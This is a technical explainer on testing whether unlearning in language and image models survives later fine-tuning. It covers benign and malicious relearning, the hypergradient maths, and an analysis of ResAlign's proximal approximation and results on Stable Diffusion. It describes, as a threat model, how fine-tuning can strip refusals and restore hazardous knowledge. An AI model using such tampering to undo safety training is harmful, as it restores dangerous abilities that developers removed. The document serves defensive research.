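# Approximating the effect of future fine-tuning when evaluating unlearning robustness

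## What is being estimated, and why not just run the fine-tuning?

Machine unlearning changes a trained model's weights so that the model loses chosen knowledge or behaviour. Developers want this for privacy, copyright and safety. A language model without knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous is less of a worry than one that has that knowledge but refuses to share it. The cleanest method would be to train a new model without the offending data, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj et al., 2026) calls that computationally infeasible for models with billions of parameters. Developers instead briefly train the existing model further with an altered objective. Gradient ascent, the simplest version, flips the sign of the usual update on a "forget set" of examples, so that each step makes the model worse at predicting them. Many methods also train on a "retain set"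 to protect the abilities the model should keep. The standard of success, according to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong et al., 2026), is a model that behaves like one retrained from scratch without the forget set.

None of the methods Shankar and colleagues reviewed strictly meets that standard. Gradient ascent in particular leaves the underlying representations largely intact, so the weights may still contain the knowledge even though ordinary prompts no longer elicit it.

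This might be tolerable if the weights never changed again, but people often fine-tune models. They train the released weights further on a smaller dataset of their own, to teach the model a company's documents or an artist's style. Relearning is the return of unlearned knowledge or behaviour after such training. Benign fine-tuning uses harmless data for ordinary purposes, while malicious fine-tuning uses data chosen to restore harmful behaviour. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for models with public weights, makes a similar distinction between accidental and malicious tampering.

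It is not very surprising that malicious fine-tuning works, but it is odder that benign fine-tuning can have a similar effect. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2024) showed that fine-tuning on general-purpose instruction data, with nothing harmful in it, partly removed refusals from models trained to refuse harmful requests. Unlearning was supposed to change models more deeply than refusal training does, but it turned out to have the same weakness.

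### Benign relearning

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu et al., 2024) tests whether fine-tuning on data that do not contain the forgotten facts can still bring them back. One experiment used WMDP, a benchmark of questions about hazardous knowledge. The researchers unlearned hazardous material on biology and cybersecurity from two open language models of seven and eight billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models on paragraphs of general background from public sources, after filtering out anything that answered a test question. GPT-4 graded the models' answers to 70 questions from 1 to 10. The average was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent and rose to 6.2 after the benign fine-tuning, close to the level before unlearning. In a variant where unlearning trained only a small set of added weights, the original model scored 5.92, three unlearning methods lowered the score to between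 1 and 1.67, and fine-tuning brought all three back above 5.

Hu and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning recovers unlearned knowledge or teaches it afresh. They used TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers about invented authors, so that no model could know the answers from elsewhere. They trained a model on TOFU, made it unlearn ten of the authors, fine-tuned it on questions that mentioned one book by each author, and asked for the other titles. A control model that had never seen TOFU got the same fine-tuning and recovered 0% of the missing titles. The unlearned model recovered 40% after 30 steps, so those titles must have come from something that unlearning had left in the weights. The rate then fell to 30% after 48 steps and 20% after 60, because the model had begun to overfit. In one case it answered "Promise by the River Algiers", a garbled copy of a title in the fine-tuning data.

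Their explanation is that unlearning objectives lower the probability of each word in the forget set but leave the associations between words in place. They tested this on a model that had memorised strings of first names containing the pair "Anthony Mark". After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. Fine-tuning on text that stopped at "Anthony" brought "Mark" back in 97% to 100% of cases if the pair had occurred five or seven times in the strings, in 23% if it had occurred three times, and never if it had occurred once.

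Relearning is not guaranteed, though. It got harder the further unlearning had gone. With RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal representation of the forget set at one layer, benign fine-tuning restored the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions but not its ability to complete sentences.

It is hard to tell which harmless datasets are risky. Hu and colleagues found that related text worked better than unrelated text, which suggests that topic matters, but Yoon and colleagues found that sentence form matters more. On TOFU, after 50 steps of gradient ascent, further training on other facts about the forgotten authors did not restore their names at all, but the names did return after a few updates on questions about entirely different people that took the form "What is the full name of the author born in...". Even very general text can be enough. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning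 for the LLM Era* (2026), fine-tuning on Wikitext, a corpus of encyclopaedia articles, returned the models unlearned by earlier methods to their original scores on WMDP's biology questions. Anyone releasing an unlearned model therefore has to consider a very wide range of later training.

### The target quantity

Some notation makes the problem precise. Let θ stand for the released weights, a vector with one entry per parameter. Later fine-tuning starts from θ, lowers some fine-tuning loss L_FT, and stops at the fine-tuned endpoint θ_FT. The difference δ = θ_FT − θ is the displacement. The harm loss L_harm is a differentiable measure of harmful ability, with lower values meaning safer. For a language model it can be minus the average prediction loss on harmful question-and-answer pairs: as the model gets better at predicting the harmful answers, L_harm goes up. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025),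 in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, do the equivalent for image generators, and write the quantity of interest as

L_harm(θ_FT) − L_harm(θ).

A positive difference means that fine-tuning has made the model more harmful. The value of L_harm before fine-tuning also matters, because a model that was never properly unlearned has little left to regain and can show a small difference. If the fine-tuning data are harmful, L_harm can rise for any model, including one that never held the knowledge, so distinguishing relearning from learning for the first time requires a control like the one on TOFU.

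The larger difficulty is that θ_FT is not one point. It depends on the data, the optimiser, the learning rate η (the size of each step) and the horizon T (the number of steps). A single small step of gradient descent already shows why the data matter. To first order,

L_harm(θ − η∇L_FT(θ)) − L_harm(θ) ≈ −η ∇L_harm(θ) · ∇L_FT(θ).

Harm rises when the two gradients point in opposing directions, so that getting better at the user's task also means getting better at the harmful one. The formula doesn't require the user's data to look harmful. Yoon and colleagues measured something close to this and found that training on sentences similar in form to the forgotten content pushed the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the content itself. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives a similar mechanism, in which a related corpus acts more strongly on the part of the model's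 output distribution that still holds the knowledge. The derivation covers only knowledge that originally came from fine-tuning.

The remaining settings matter as well, even the random seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless instructions several times, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. At the same learning rate, the defence in *Representation Noising* (2024) held for three passes through the attack data with one seed but failed within a single pass with another.

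The length of fine-tuning also matters. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) continued malicious fine-tuning of defended models and found that the model was more harmful at the end than at release in all 72 runs. But longer fine-tuning does not always do more damage, as the falling recovery rates on TOFU show. Yoon and colleagues reanalysed an earlier benchmark that had compared relearning datasets after one pass through each. Because the datasets differed in size, the models had received different numbers of updates. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same step budget and used the best step for each, most of the apparent advantage of on-topic data disappeared.

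The target is therefore a distribution over fine-tuning runs, and any single measured value is one draw from it. For benign fine-tuning, the natural summary is an average over the runs that ordinary users are likely to make, perhaps with attention to the bad tail. For malicious fine-tuning, it is the worst case over everything an attacker could try. This worst case should exclude runs that destroy the model's competence, since an attacker gains little from an incompetent model that complies with everything. Hossain and colleagues therefore count only runs that lower the model's score on a general knowledge test by at most a tenth.

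To estimate the worst case, they put 21 models through nine attacks and tried 40 settings for each model-attack pair, which took more than 7,500 runs. Even that gives only a lower bound on the true maximum, because a search can miss the worst setting. Fraser and colleagues note that experiments in this field are usually run only once, with one fixed set of parameters, because of the computing they require.

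### Scoring a model and training one

Running the fine-tuning is a good way to score a finished model, though it takes a lot of compute and covers only the runs the tester thought of. For each run, the tester simply trains the model, stops, and measures L_harm at the endpoint. Scoring requires only that value, so an approximation is good enough if it gives roughly the right number, or even if it only ranks models in the right order.

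Training a model to resist relearning asks for more. Li and colleagues minimise

L_harm(θ) + α R(θ) + β [L_harm(θ_FT) − L_harm(θ)],

where R penalises damage to the model's ordinary abilities and α and β are weights. (At β = 1 the harm at the starting point cancels, and the defender simply minimises harm after fine-tuning.) Gradient descent on this objective needs the derivative of L_harm(θ_FT) with respect to θ, which is the hypergradient. It is easy to confuse with the ordinary gradient of L_harm evaluated at θ_FT. The ordinary gradient describes how to improve the endpoint, but the defender cannot touch the endpoint. The defender chooses θ, someone else runs the fine-tuning, and the hypergradient describes how a change in the starting weights carries through that whole run.

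An approximation can be good for one purpose and bad for the other. If it underestimates the harm by the same amount at every θ, its values are wrong but its hypergradient is exact. Small errors that fluctuate quickly as θ changes leave the values roughly right but make the hypergradient useless. Training also multiplies the compute needed, because every update changes θ and so requires a new fine-tuning run from the new starting point.

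### Differentiating through the run

For plain gradient descent it is possible to write the hypergradient down exactly. Set θ₀ = θ and let each step be

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L_FT(θₜ),  for t = 0, 1, …, T − 1,

with θ_FT = θ_T. Now nudge θₜ slightly. The nudge reaches θₜ₊₁ in two ways: directly, through the first term, and indirectly, because the gradient at the nudged point is a little different. The second effect depends on the Hessian Hₜ, the matrix of second derivatives of L_FT at θₜ. With I for the identity matrix,

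∂θₜ₊₁/∂θₜ = I − ηHₜ.

The chain rule multiplies these factors, one for each step. Applying the result to the gradient of L_harm at the endpoint, which we can call g, gives

∇_θ L_harm(θ_FT) = (I − ηH₀)(I − ηH₁) ⋯ (I − ηH_(T−1)) g.

Real fine-tuning has the same structure, but each step usually uses a different batch of data, which changes the Hessian, and optimisers such as Adam carry running averages from step to step, which makes the factors larger.

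For a single weight with constant curvature h, the product reduces to (1 − ηh) raised to the power T. If ηh is 0.1, the factor is about 0.35 after 10 steps and 0.00003 after 100, so the run almost erases the effect of the starting point, and anything the defender does to that weight in advance makes little difference. If ηh is −0.1, meaning the loss curves downwards, the factor is nearly 14,000 after 100 steps, so a tiny change at the start produces a huge one at the end. A large model has directions of both positive and negative curvature. *Glocal Hypergradient Estimation with Koopman Operator* (2024) lists such vanishing and exploding gradients among the limitations of differentiating through long runs, so even a developer with unlimited memory might not get a usable signal.

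Memory is the more immediate obstacle. For a seven-billion-parameter model, each Hessian would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, but software can compute a Hessian-vector product, the matrix times a vector, without forming the matrix. The calculation can therefore start from g and apply one factor at a time. However, it has to apply the factors from the last step to the first, and each Hessian depends on the weights at its own step, which fine-tuning produces from first to last. The straightforward solution is to store the weights from every step. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (2015) describes this approach and already judged it unworkable for the much smaller networks of its day. At two bytes per weight, a thousand steps of a seven-billion-parameter model would take 14 terabytes, before counting the intermediate results that each Hessian-vector product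 needs.

Several methods reduce the memory needed, but each has a drawback. Recomputing the trajectory during the backward pass saves memory but takes more time. Carrying derivatives forward along with the run avoids storing the trajectory, but in its basic form needs a separate pass for every parameter. Keeping only the last few steps and ignoring the rest introduces error. *Memory-Efficient Gradient Unrolling for Large-Scale Bi-level Optimization* (2024) gives a bound on this error, which grows exponentially as fewer steps are kept. The bound assumes a strongly convex loss, roughly one shaped like a single bowl, and neural network losses are not strongly convex.

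Researchers therefore use substitutes, which fall into four families. A proximal approximation replaces the whole run with the weights that minimise L_FT plus a penalty on squared distance from θ, as in ResAlign, by Li and colleagues. Neighbourhood methods examine the loss at weights close to θ, without identifying which fine-tuning run would lead there. Simulation methods run the fine-tuning for fewer steps than a real user or attacker might, or reuse a displacement δ from an earlier run. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) does the latter. Training-free predictors compute a score from the original and unlearned models alone. The score in *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) depends on which weights unlearning moved as well as how far it moved them.

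## How can one proximal problem stand in for a whole fine-tuning run?

The exact hypergradient depends on every step of the run, because each step contributes its own factor I − ηHₜ. The proximal approximation replaces the steps with a rough description of the endpoint, in which θ_FT fits the fine-tuning data better than θ does and is not far from θ. Most fine-tuning fits this description, because people usually start from a capable model, train it briefly at a small learning rate, and stop long before the weights reach a minimum of L_FT. If a single equation determines the endpoint, we can differentiate that equation to find how the endpoint depends on θ, without storing the training trajectory.

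### The proximal point and the Moreau envelope

The proximal problem is to find the weights z that minimise

L_FT(z) + ‖z − θ‖² / (2γ).

The first term is lower for weights that fit the user's data better, and the second penalizes distance from the released weights θ. The proximity coefficient γ controls the strength of this penalty. When γ is small, the penalty is strong and the solution stays close to θ, whereas when γ is large, the penalty is weak and the solution lies near a minimum of L_FT.

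The proximal point, p(θ), is the complete set of weights z that achieves the minimum, and the Moreau envelope, M(θ), is the minimum value, a single number. Suppose the model has one weight, the loss is L_FT(z) = z²/2, and θ and γ both equal 1. The sum z²/2 + (z − 1)²/2 is smallest at z = 0.5, so the proximal point is 0.5. Both terms equal 0.125 there, so the envelope is 0.25.

The approximation replaces θ_FT with the proximal point because L_harm needs a set of weights as its input. The envelope is easier to differentiate, since its gradient, (θ − p(θ))/γ, contains no Hessian, but it only measures how well the user's own training could go, and the defender cares about harm.

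Papers nevertheless tend to name the method after the envelope. Li and colleagues describe the fine-tuned weights in ResAlign as "the minimizer of the following Moreau envelope" and then write out the proximal problem. Taken literally, that phrase describes the wrong weights, because the envelope of a convex loss has the same minimiser as the loss itself. *An Augmented Lagrangian Value Function Method for Lower-level Constrained Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2025) lists this as a standard property. In the one-weight example that minimiser is 0, where fine-tuning would end if it ran forever.

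### Where the method comes from

The envelope goes back to Moreau (1965). *Moreau Envelope Based Difference-of-weakly-Convex Reformulation and Algorithm for Bilevel Programs* (2023) credits him and uses the envelope as a smooth replacement for a function with kinks. A bilevel program is one optimisation problem nested inside another. The defender's problem is a bilevel program because the outer problem is to choose θ and the inner problem is the fine-tuning that someone else will run from it. The 2023 paper assumes that the inner problem is convex. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in *Moreau Envelope for Nonconvex Bi-level Optimization*. More recent work, such as *Improved KKT Complexity for First-Order Bilevel Optimization under Weak Lower-Level Convexity* (2026), cites the 2024 paper throughout.

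This branch of the literature studies the envelope itself. M(θ) can never exceed L_FT(θ), since staying at z = θ is always allowed and incurs no penalty. The two are equal only if no other point lowers the loss by more than the penalty for moving there. An algorithm can therefore force the inner problem to a solution by requiring L_FT(θ) ≤ M(θ), without needing to know how the minimiser moves. *A Single-Loop Bilevel Deep Learning Method for Optimal Control of Obstacle Problems* (2026), which applies the technique to a physics problem, explains that without convexity the constraint ensures only a stationary point, where the gradient is zero but the loss may not be at its lowest.

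ResAlign's calculation comes from meta-learning, which looks for starting weights from which brief training on a new task will work well. This problem has the same structure as the defender's, but a different goal. A method called MAML trained the starting weights by differentiating through a few steps of gradient descent. In *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019) wanted to allow many more steps, but long runs led to memory limits and vanishing gradients. They observed that stopping after a few steps had implicitly regularised the weights by keeping them near their start, and they made this explicit by adding the proximal penalty to the inner training loss. (They write the coefficient as λ = 1/γ, so a larger λ means less movement.) A later survey, *Learning with Limited Samples* (2022), explains the method's adapted weights as a proximal mapping but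 doesn't mention the envelope's value.

Li and colleagues name the method of Rajeswaran and colleagues as the closest technical precursor to ResAlign. Rajeswaran and colleagues control the inner training and include the penalty in its loss, so their adapted weights approximately minimise the proximal problem. In ResAlign, the fine-tuning minimises L_FT alone, and the penalty appears only when the defender computes the hypergradient. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage because it places no constraint on the user's training. A defender could hardly ask every user to add a penalty anyway. But ResAlign then has to assume that fine-tuning without the penalty still approximately minimises the proximal problem, which is an empirical claim about someone else's training run and might be false.

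### Deriving the hypergradient

At the minimum of the proximal problem, the gradient with respect to z is zero. Writing p for p(θ), this optimality condition is

∇L_FT(p) + (p − θ)/γ = 0,

or equivalently p = θ − γ∇L_FT(p). This looks like one step of gradient descent with learning rate γ, except that the gradient comes from the destination instead of the starting point. Because p appears on both sides, the equation defines it only implicitly.

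The implicit function theorem makes it possible to differentiate p anyway, as long as the matrix H + I/γ is invertible. Here H is the Hessian of L_FT at p. Nudge θ by a small vector dθ, and let dp be the resulting movement of p. The optimality condition holds both before and after the nudge, so its left side cannot change. The first term changes by H dp and the second by (dp − dθ)/γ, which gives

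H dp + (dp − dθ)/γ = 0.

Collecting the dp terms and multiplying by γ,

dp = (I + γH)⁻¹ dθ.

This one matrix replaces the product of T factors in the exact calculation. Rajeswaran and colleagues prove the same formula and emphasise that it depends only on the final weights, not on the path taken to reach them.

What remains is the chain rule. The nudge changes L_harm(p) by g · dp, where g is the ordinary gradient of L_harm at the endpoint. The Hessian is symmetric, so the inverse matrix can act on g instead of on dθ. The hypergradient, which we can call x, is therefore (I + γH)⁻¹g, and it solves the linear system

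(H + I/γ) x = g/γ.

ResAlign then updates the released weights by descending along (1 − β)∇L_harm(θ) + α∇R(θ) + βx, where α and β are the coefficients in its objective.

An eigenvector of the Hessian H is a direction in which H acts as multiplication by a single curvature h. Along it, (I + γH)⁻¹ divides by 1 + γh. If L_FT curves steeply upwards in that direction, fine-tuning would mostly erase a change made by the defender, and the division shrinks that part of g accordingly. If L_FT is flat there, fine-tuning would not reverse the change, and that part of g stays the same. The hypergradient therefore gives more weight to changes that later training is unlikely to undo, whereas the ordinary gradient g contains no information about which changes would last.

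ResAlign simulates a short fine-tuning run, takes the final weights as θ_FT, and evaluates both g and H there. It therefore measures harm at the end of an actual, though short, run. It uses the proximal problem only to get the derivative and never solves it.

### Solving the linear system

Solving the system takes only Hessian-vector products. Multiplying it by γ and rearranging gives x = g − γHx, which suggests a simple procedure. Start with x = 0, and repeatedly replace x with

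g − γHx.

This is a form of Richardson iteration, and ResAlign runs it five times. (The first version of the paper printed an iteration that agreed with its own linear system only at γ = 1, the value in its experiments. The current version, from December 2025, is correct for every γ.)

The first pass returns g. Defences that use this common "first-order" approximation treat the endpoint as if it moved one-for-one with the starting point, so that ∂θ_FT/∂θ is the identity matrix. The second pass gives g − γHg, the third adds γ²H²g, and so on, with each new term correcting the previous one for curvature.

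Each pass multiplies the remaining error along a direction with curvature h by −γh, so the iteration converges when γ times the largest absolute eigenvalue of H is below 1. Convergence is fast well below that limit and slow near it. Five passes leave an error of about 3% of the correct answer at γh = 0.5, and 59% at γh = 0.9. At γh = 1 the result alternates between g and zero, and above 1 the error grows with each pass. At γh = 5, for example, the correct answer along that direction is one-sixth of g, but five passes return 521 times g.

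An even number of passes would be worse. At γh = 5, four passes return −104 times g, which would push the defender the wrong way. An odd number always returns a positive multiple of g, so ResAlign's five passes preserve the sign, but they would still give the most weight to the steep directions, which the exact solution is supposed to suppress. Li and colleagues clip gradients to stabilise training, but clipping a vector's overall length doesn't restore the proportions between its components.

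They report that the iteration converges within a few passes on their image generators. If so, the curvature in the directions that matter for g was well below 1/γ. They also found that larger values of γ made training less stable, which fits the convergence condition too, although they attribute the instability to higher variance in the estimated hypergradient.

The conjugate gradient method, which Rajeswaran and colleagues use, would remove part of the problem because it places no upper limit on curvature. It also needs only Hessian-vector products, and it works whenever H + I/γ is positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are above zero. Richardson iteration can also be made to converge in this case by taking smaller steps, but this requires more passes.

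Rajeswaran and colleagues tested their version on a regression problem with an exact answer. They made the problem badly conditioned, with very different curvatures in different directions, so that gradient descent would need many steps. Two conjugate gradient steps left a small permanent error in the hypergradient, and five removed it. For the same number of inner training steps, the implicit method also came closer to the exact answer than differentiating through the path did. But the exact answer was for the proximal problem, so the experiment tested the solver and didn't test whether ordinary fine-tuning resembles a proximal problem.

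Their experiments on image recognition give some idea of how much the curvature correction helps. In one task, a small network had to tell apart 20 handwritten characters after seeing one example of each. Accuracy was 89.4% with the first-order approximation, 94.5% with the implicit hypergradient, and 95.8% with full differentiation through the steps. On a harder set of photographs, the three methods scored 48.1%, 49.0% and 48.7%, with error margins of nearly two points, so the choice made no clear difference. The networks had thousands of parameters, far fewer than a modern image generator or language model.

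### A quadratic example

How well does a proximal point imitate gradient descent? A quadratic loss allows an exact comparison. Take a single weight and let

L_FT(θ) = (h/2)(θ − m)²,

where h is the curvature and m is the value that suits the user's data best (for positive h). The starting offset is θ − m. After T steps of gradient descent, a fraction (1 − ηh)^T of it remains. Solving the optimality condition shows that the proximal point keeps a fraction 1/(1 + γh).

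These fractions are also the derivatives of the endpoint with respect to θ, so they determine the hypergradient as well as the endpoint's position. The table uses η = 0.1 and T = 10 for gradient descent, and γ = 1 for the proximal point. The fourth column gives the derivative that ResAlign's solver would return after five passes, and the last column gives the γ at which the proximal point would match gradient descent exactly.

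| Curvature h | Kept by gradient descent | Kept by proximal point | Derivative from five solver passes | Matching γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.629 | 2.000 | 1.938 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.904 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 0.349 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.87 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.167 | 521 | 205 |

At curvature 0.1 the two fractions agree very closely because, for small h, they are approximately 1 − ηTh and 1 − γh, which are equal when γ = ηT. Here ηT is 1. Comparing displacements gives the same rule. Gradient descent moves the weights by −η times the sum of T gradients. If the gradient hardly changes during the run, that sum is about T times the final gradient, so the displacement is about −ηT∇L_FT(θ_FT). The proximal point is displaced by exactly −γ∇L_FT(p).

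The two fractions no longer agree in steeper directions. The fraction that gradient descent keeps shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, while 1/(1 + γh) falls slowly. Raising γ to 1.87 would make the row for curvature 1 match, but the row for 0.1 would no longer match. A large model has directions of many curvatures, so no single γ matches them all. Rajeswaran and colleagues mention that the coefficient could be a vector or a full matrix, which would allow a separate value for each weight or direction, but someone would then have to choose or learn them all.

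In steep directions, the proximal point with γ = ηT also consistently overstates how much of the starting offset survives. This is welcome in meta-learning, where Rajeswaran and colleagues wanted the trained weights to remain dependent on the starting weights. For a defender, it makes unlearning look too robust, because the approximation retains changes that a long run would erase.

A poorly chosen γ can still give the defender a useful direction. On a quadratic with many weights, gradient descent and the proximal problem multiply the component of g along each eigen-direction by different numbers, but both numbers are positive as long as ηh stays below 1 and γh stays above −1. A small enough step against the proximal hypergradient then reduces harm after fine-tuning. So does a small enough step against g itself, so any advantage of the proximal method has to come from how it weights the directions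 relative to one another.

### When the approximation is accurate

The proximal formula uses only the Hessian at the endpoint, but real losses are not quadratic, so the Hessian changes as the weights move. This matters less if the weights move only a little compared with the distance over which the Hessian changes. All the Hₜ are then nearly equal to H, and plain gradient descent behaves much as in the table, with one row for each eigen-direction. Li and colleagues argue that image generators suit the method because they usually need only small updates to learn something new. Some ways of personalising them change only one embedding, the vector that represents one word of the prompt.

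The proximal problem also needs a well-defined solution, which requires H + I/γ to be positive definite. This means L_FT can curve downwards, but only by less than 1/γ. At curvature −1 and γ = 1, the downward curve of the loss cancels the upward curve of the penalty. Their sum is then a straight line, which has no minimum unless it is flat, even though ten steps of gradient descent would only have multiplied the offset by 2.59. In optimisation theory, losses with limited downward curvature are called weakly convex. *A Single-Loop Bilevel Deep Learning Method for Optimal Control of Obstacle Problems* defines a function as weakly convex with constant w if adding (w/2)‖θ‖² to it makes it convex. For such a function, any γ below 1/w gives a unique proximal point.

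Representing a longer fine-tuning run requires a larger γ, but a larger γ tolerates less downward curvature and, with Richardson iteration, less upward curvature too.

The remaining condition is that the endpoint should nearly satisfy the optimality equation. This one is easy to test. After a simulated run, compute the residual

r = ∇L_FT(θ_FT) + (θ_FT − θ)/γ.

If r is zero, θ_FT is a stationary point of the proximal problem, and it is at least a local minimum if H + I/γ is positive definite there. If r is nearly as long as the gradient, the penalty term barely balances the gradient, and the run stopped far short of the proximal solution. If the penalty term dominates r, the run went too far. The test takes one more gradient, which should be averaged over the whole fine-tuning dataset. For an image generator, it should also be averaged over several random draws of noise, because noise is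 part of the training loss and a single draw could obscure the residual.

The same two vectors give the γ that fits the run best. In terms of the displacement δ, the least-squares choice is

γ_fit = −δ · ∇L_FT(θ_FT) / ‖∇L_FT(θ_FT)‖².

For the one-weight quadratic, this recovers the last column of the table. For a large model, checking the angle between δ and −∇L_FT(θ_FT) is also useful, because no value of γ will make the residual small if the two vectors point in clearly different directions.

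The residual connects to a formal guarantee. Suppose μ is a positive lower bound on the eigenvalues of H + I/γ everywhere in the region of interest. Then the distance d between θ_FT and the true proximal point is at most ‖r‖/μ. Rajeswaran and colleagues bound the resulting error in the hypergradient. In the notation used here, it is at most

(2ρB/(γμ²) + S/(γμ)) d + e,

where B limits the length of the gradient of L_harm, S limits its curvature, ρ measures how quickly the Hessian of L_FT can change, and e is the error left by the linear solver. The bound holds when d is less than μ/(2ρ). It degrades quickly as μ approaches zero, which is what happens when the loss curves downwards by almost 1/γ.

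However, the bound applies only to the distance from the hypergradient of the proximal problem. The defender wants the hypergradient of the real run, and a small residual doesn't guarantee that the two agree. The earlier quadratic with two weights, one of curvature 0.1 and the other of curvature 1, shows how they can differ. If the second weight starts exactly at its best value, gradient descent never moves it. Setting γ = 1.06 then makes the residual essentially zero, so the proximal point lands where the run did. But if the defender shifted the second weight's starting value slightly, 0.349 of the shift would remain after ten steps of gradient descent, while the proximal formula predicts 0.486. The residual misses this error because it tests the approximation only along the direction in which the run moved, and the hypergradient also depends on the other directions.

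### Checking ResAlign's own settings

Li and colleagues set γ = 1 and take their endpoints from simulated runs of 5, 10, 20 or 30 steps at learning rates of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶, leaving out some combinations of a high learning rate with many steps. For plain gradient descent, ηT therefore lies between 0.000005 and 0.003, so γ is more than 300 times the largest value. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, ηT would reach 1 only after 100,000 steps. By default, they evaluate the finished model with longer runs of 200 steps at that rate, but ηT is still only 0.002.

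The mismatch also has large effects. Along a direction of curvature 1, with γ = 1, a run with ηT = 0.003 keeps 99.7% of the starting offset, while the proximal point keeps half. The run moves the parameters by only about 0.003 times the gradient, so its endpoint is far from satisfying the proximal optimality condition, with a residual about 99.7% as long as the gradient.

Li and colleagues justify the approximation by noting that a few small steps keep θ_FT close to θ. This is true, but it is a reason to use a small γ. At γ = 1, the penalty is too weak to keep the proximal point as close to θ as θ_FT is.

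Li and colleagues found that models trained with the proximal hypergradient regained noticeably less harmful ability than models trained with the first-order approximation, which uses the ordinary gradient g. Greater accuracy doesn't seem to explain this result. At γ = 1, the five-pass solver is reliable only if all curvatures lie between −1 and 1. If they do, and the Hessian is roughly constant, plain gradient descent with ηT = 0.003 multiplies each part of g by a number between 0.997 and 1.003. The ordinary gradient would then be within 0.3% of the exact hypergradient, and the proximal correction would make it less accurate.

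Part of the explanation could be that some of the simulated runs use Adam instead of plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, so a weight can move by roughly η per step even if its gradient is tiny. After 30 steps at 10⁻⁴, it might have moved by 0.003. Setting γ = 1 describes that movement well if the weight's final gradient is also about 0.003, but γ has to be 100 if the gradient is a hundred times smaller. The rule γ ≈ ηT therefore no longer applies, and the best γ differs from weight to weight.

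A proximal problem that matched Adam's endpoint could still have a different derivative with respect to the starting weights θ. On its first step, Adam moves each weight by about η in the direction that lowers the loss, regardless of how steep the slope is. A small change to θ alters the slope but usually not its sign, so the step stays almost the same and the weights after it shift by about as much as θ did. At least for the first step, the derivative is therefore close to the identity, as the first-order approximation assumes.

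Other simulated runs use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The resulting displacement is limited to a restricted set of directions. The gradient with respect to the full weights generally lies outside that set, so no γ can bring the full residual to zero.

Li and colleagues call the method configuration-agnostic because it needs only the final weights. It is therefore easy to use with any optimiser, including ones that are awkward to differentiate through. However, the method computes the same hypergradient for two runs on the same data that end at the same weights, even if one used Adam, the other used plain gradient descent, and their true hypergradients differ.

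Setting γ = 1 can also be read more favourably, as a deliberate allowance for more fine-tuning than the simulation contains. The simulated runs are much shorter than the fine-tuning that the defender is worried about, and a large γ discounts changes in steep directions as a much longer run would. However, g and H still come from the end of the short run, where the weights have barely moved. It may be more realistic to treat γ as a tuning parameter that sets how strongly to discount the directions that fine-tuning could overwrite. Its value then has to be justified by how the resulting models behave after real fine-tuning, not by the derivation alone.

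## How well has the proximal approximation worked in experiments?

Almost all the evidence on unlearning comes from the paper that introduced ResAlign. Li and colleagues worked with Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open image generator that often produces sexual images, even from prompts that don't ask for them. They wanted to remove this ability and keep it from returning when someone fine-tunes the model for another purpose.

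### The training set-up

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from noise and gradually removing it. Its training loss, the denoising loss, measures the error in its noise predictions. ResAlign's L_harm is the negative of the denoising loss on images generated from 150 unsafe prompts, so lowering L_harm makes the model worse at denoising such images. The penalty R keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original model on 140 harmless prompts.

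The remaining term in the objective is the rise in L_harm after fine-tuning. Before each update, ResAlign simulates several short fine-tuning runs from the current weights and averages their proximal hypergradients. Each run lasts 5 to 30 steps, with a randomly chosen learning rate, optimiser and training method (full or LoRA). It uses either the ordinary denoising loss or a version from DreamBooth, a popular method for teaching a generator one particular person or object.

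The data for these runs are images generated from 100 prompts, sampled at random from a pool that combines DiffusionDB with a set of unsafe prompts. DiffusionDB collects prompts and images from real Stable Diffusion users, and the unsafe prompts include the ones that define L_harm. The simulations therefore included some malicious fine-tuning, although the main tests use benign data.

### Main results

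The Inappropriate Rate is the fraction of generated images that a nudity detector flags. Li and colleagues generated images from the 931 prompts in the sexual category of I2P, a collection of real users' prompts that had produced harmful images. Only about 1.5% of the prompts in the full collection are explicitly toxic, so the rate mostly reflects how readily a model produces sexual images without being explicitly asked for them.

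They fine-tuned each model for 200 steps by default and averaged the results over three runs. One dataset was pictures of people and artistic styles from DreamBench++, whose publisher certifies that it contains nothing sexually explicit. The other was 100 examples from DiffusionDB, which has no such certification. None of these examples had appeared in the simulations. The table combines their main comparison with a later one that added three more unlearning methods (RACE, Receler and RECE).

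| Model | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.3598 | – | – |
| SafeGen | 0.1199 | 0.3154 | 0.3344 |
| LCFDSD-LT | 0.1833 | 0.2467 | 0.2832 |
| LCFDSD-NG | 0.0788 | 0.2238 | 0.2474 |
| ESD | 0.0677 | 0.1661 | 0.2209 |
| Receler | 0.063 | 0.142 | 0.183 |
| RACE | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.217 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.0183 | 0.1038 | 0.2975 |
| RECE | 0.043 | 0.074 | 0.116 |
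| ResAlign | 0.0014 | 0.0186 | 0.0687 |

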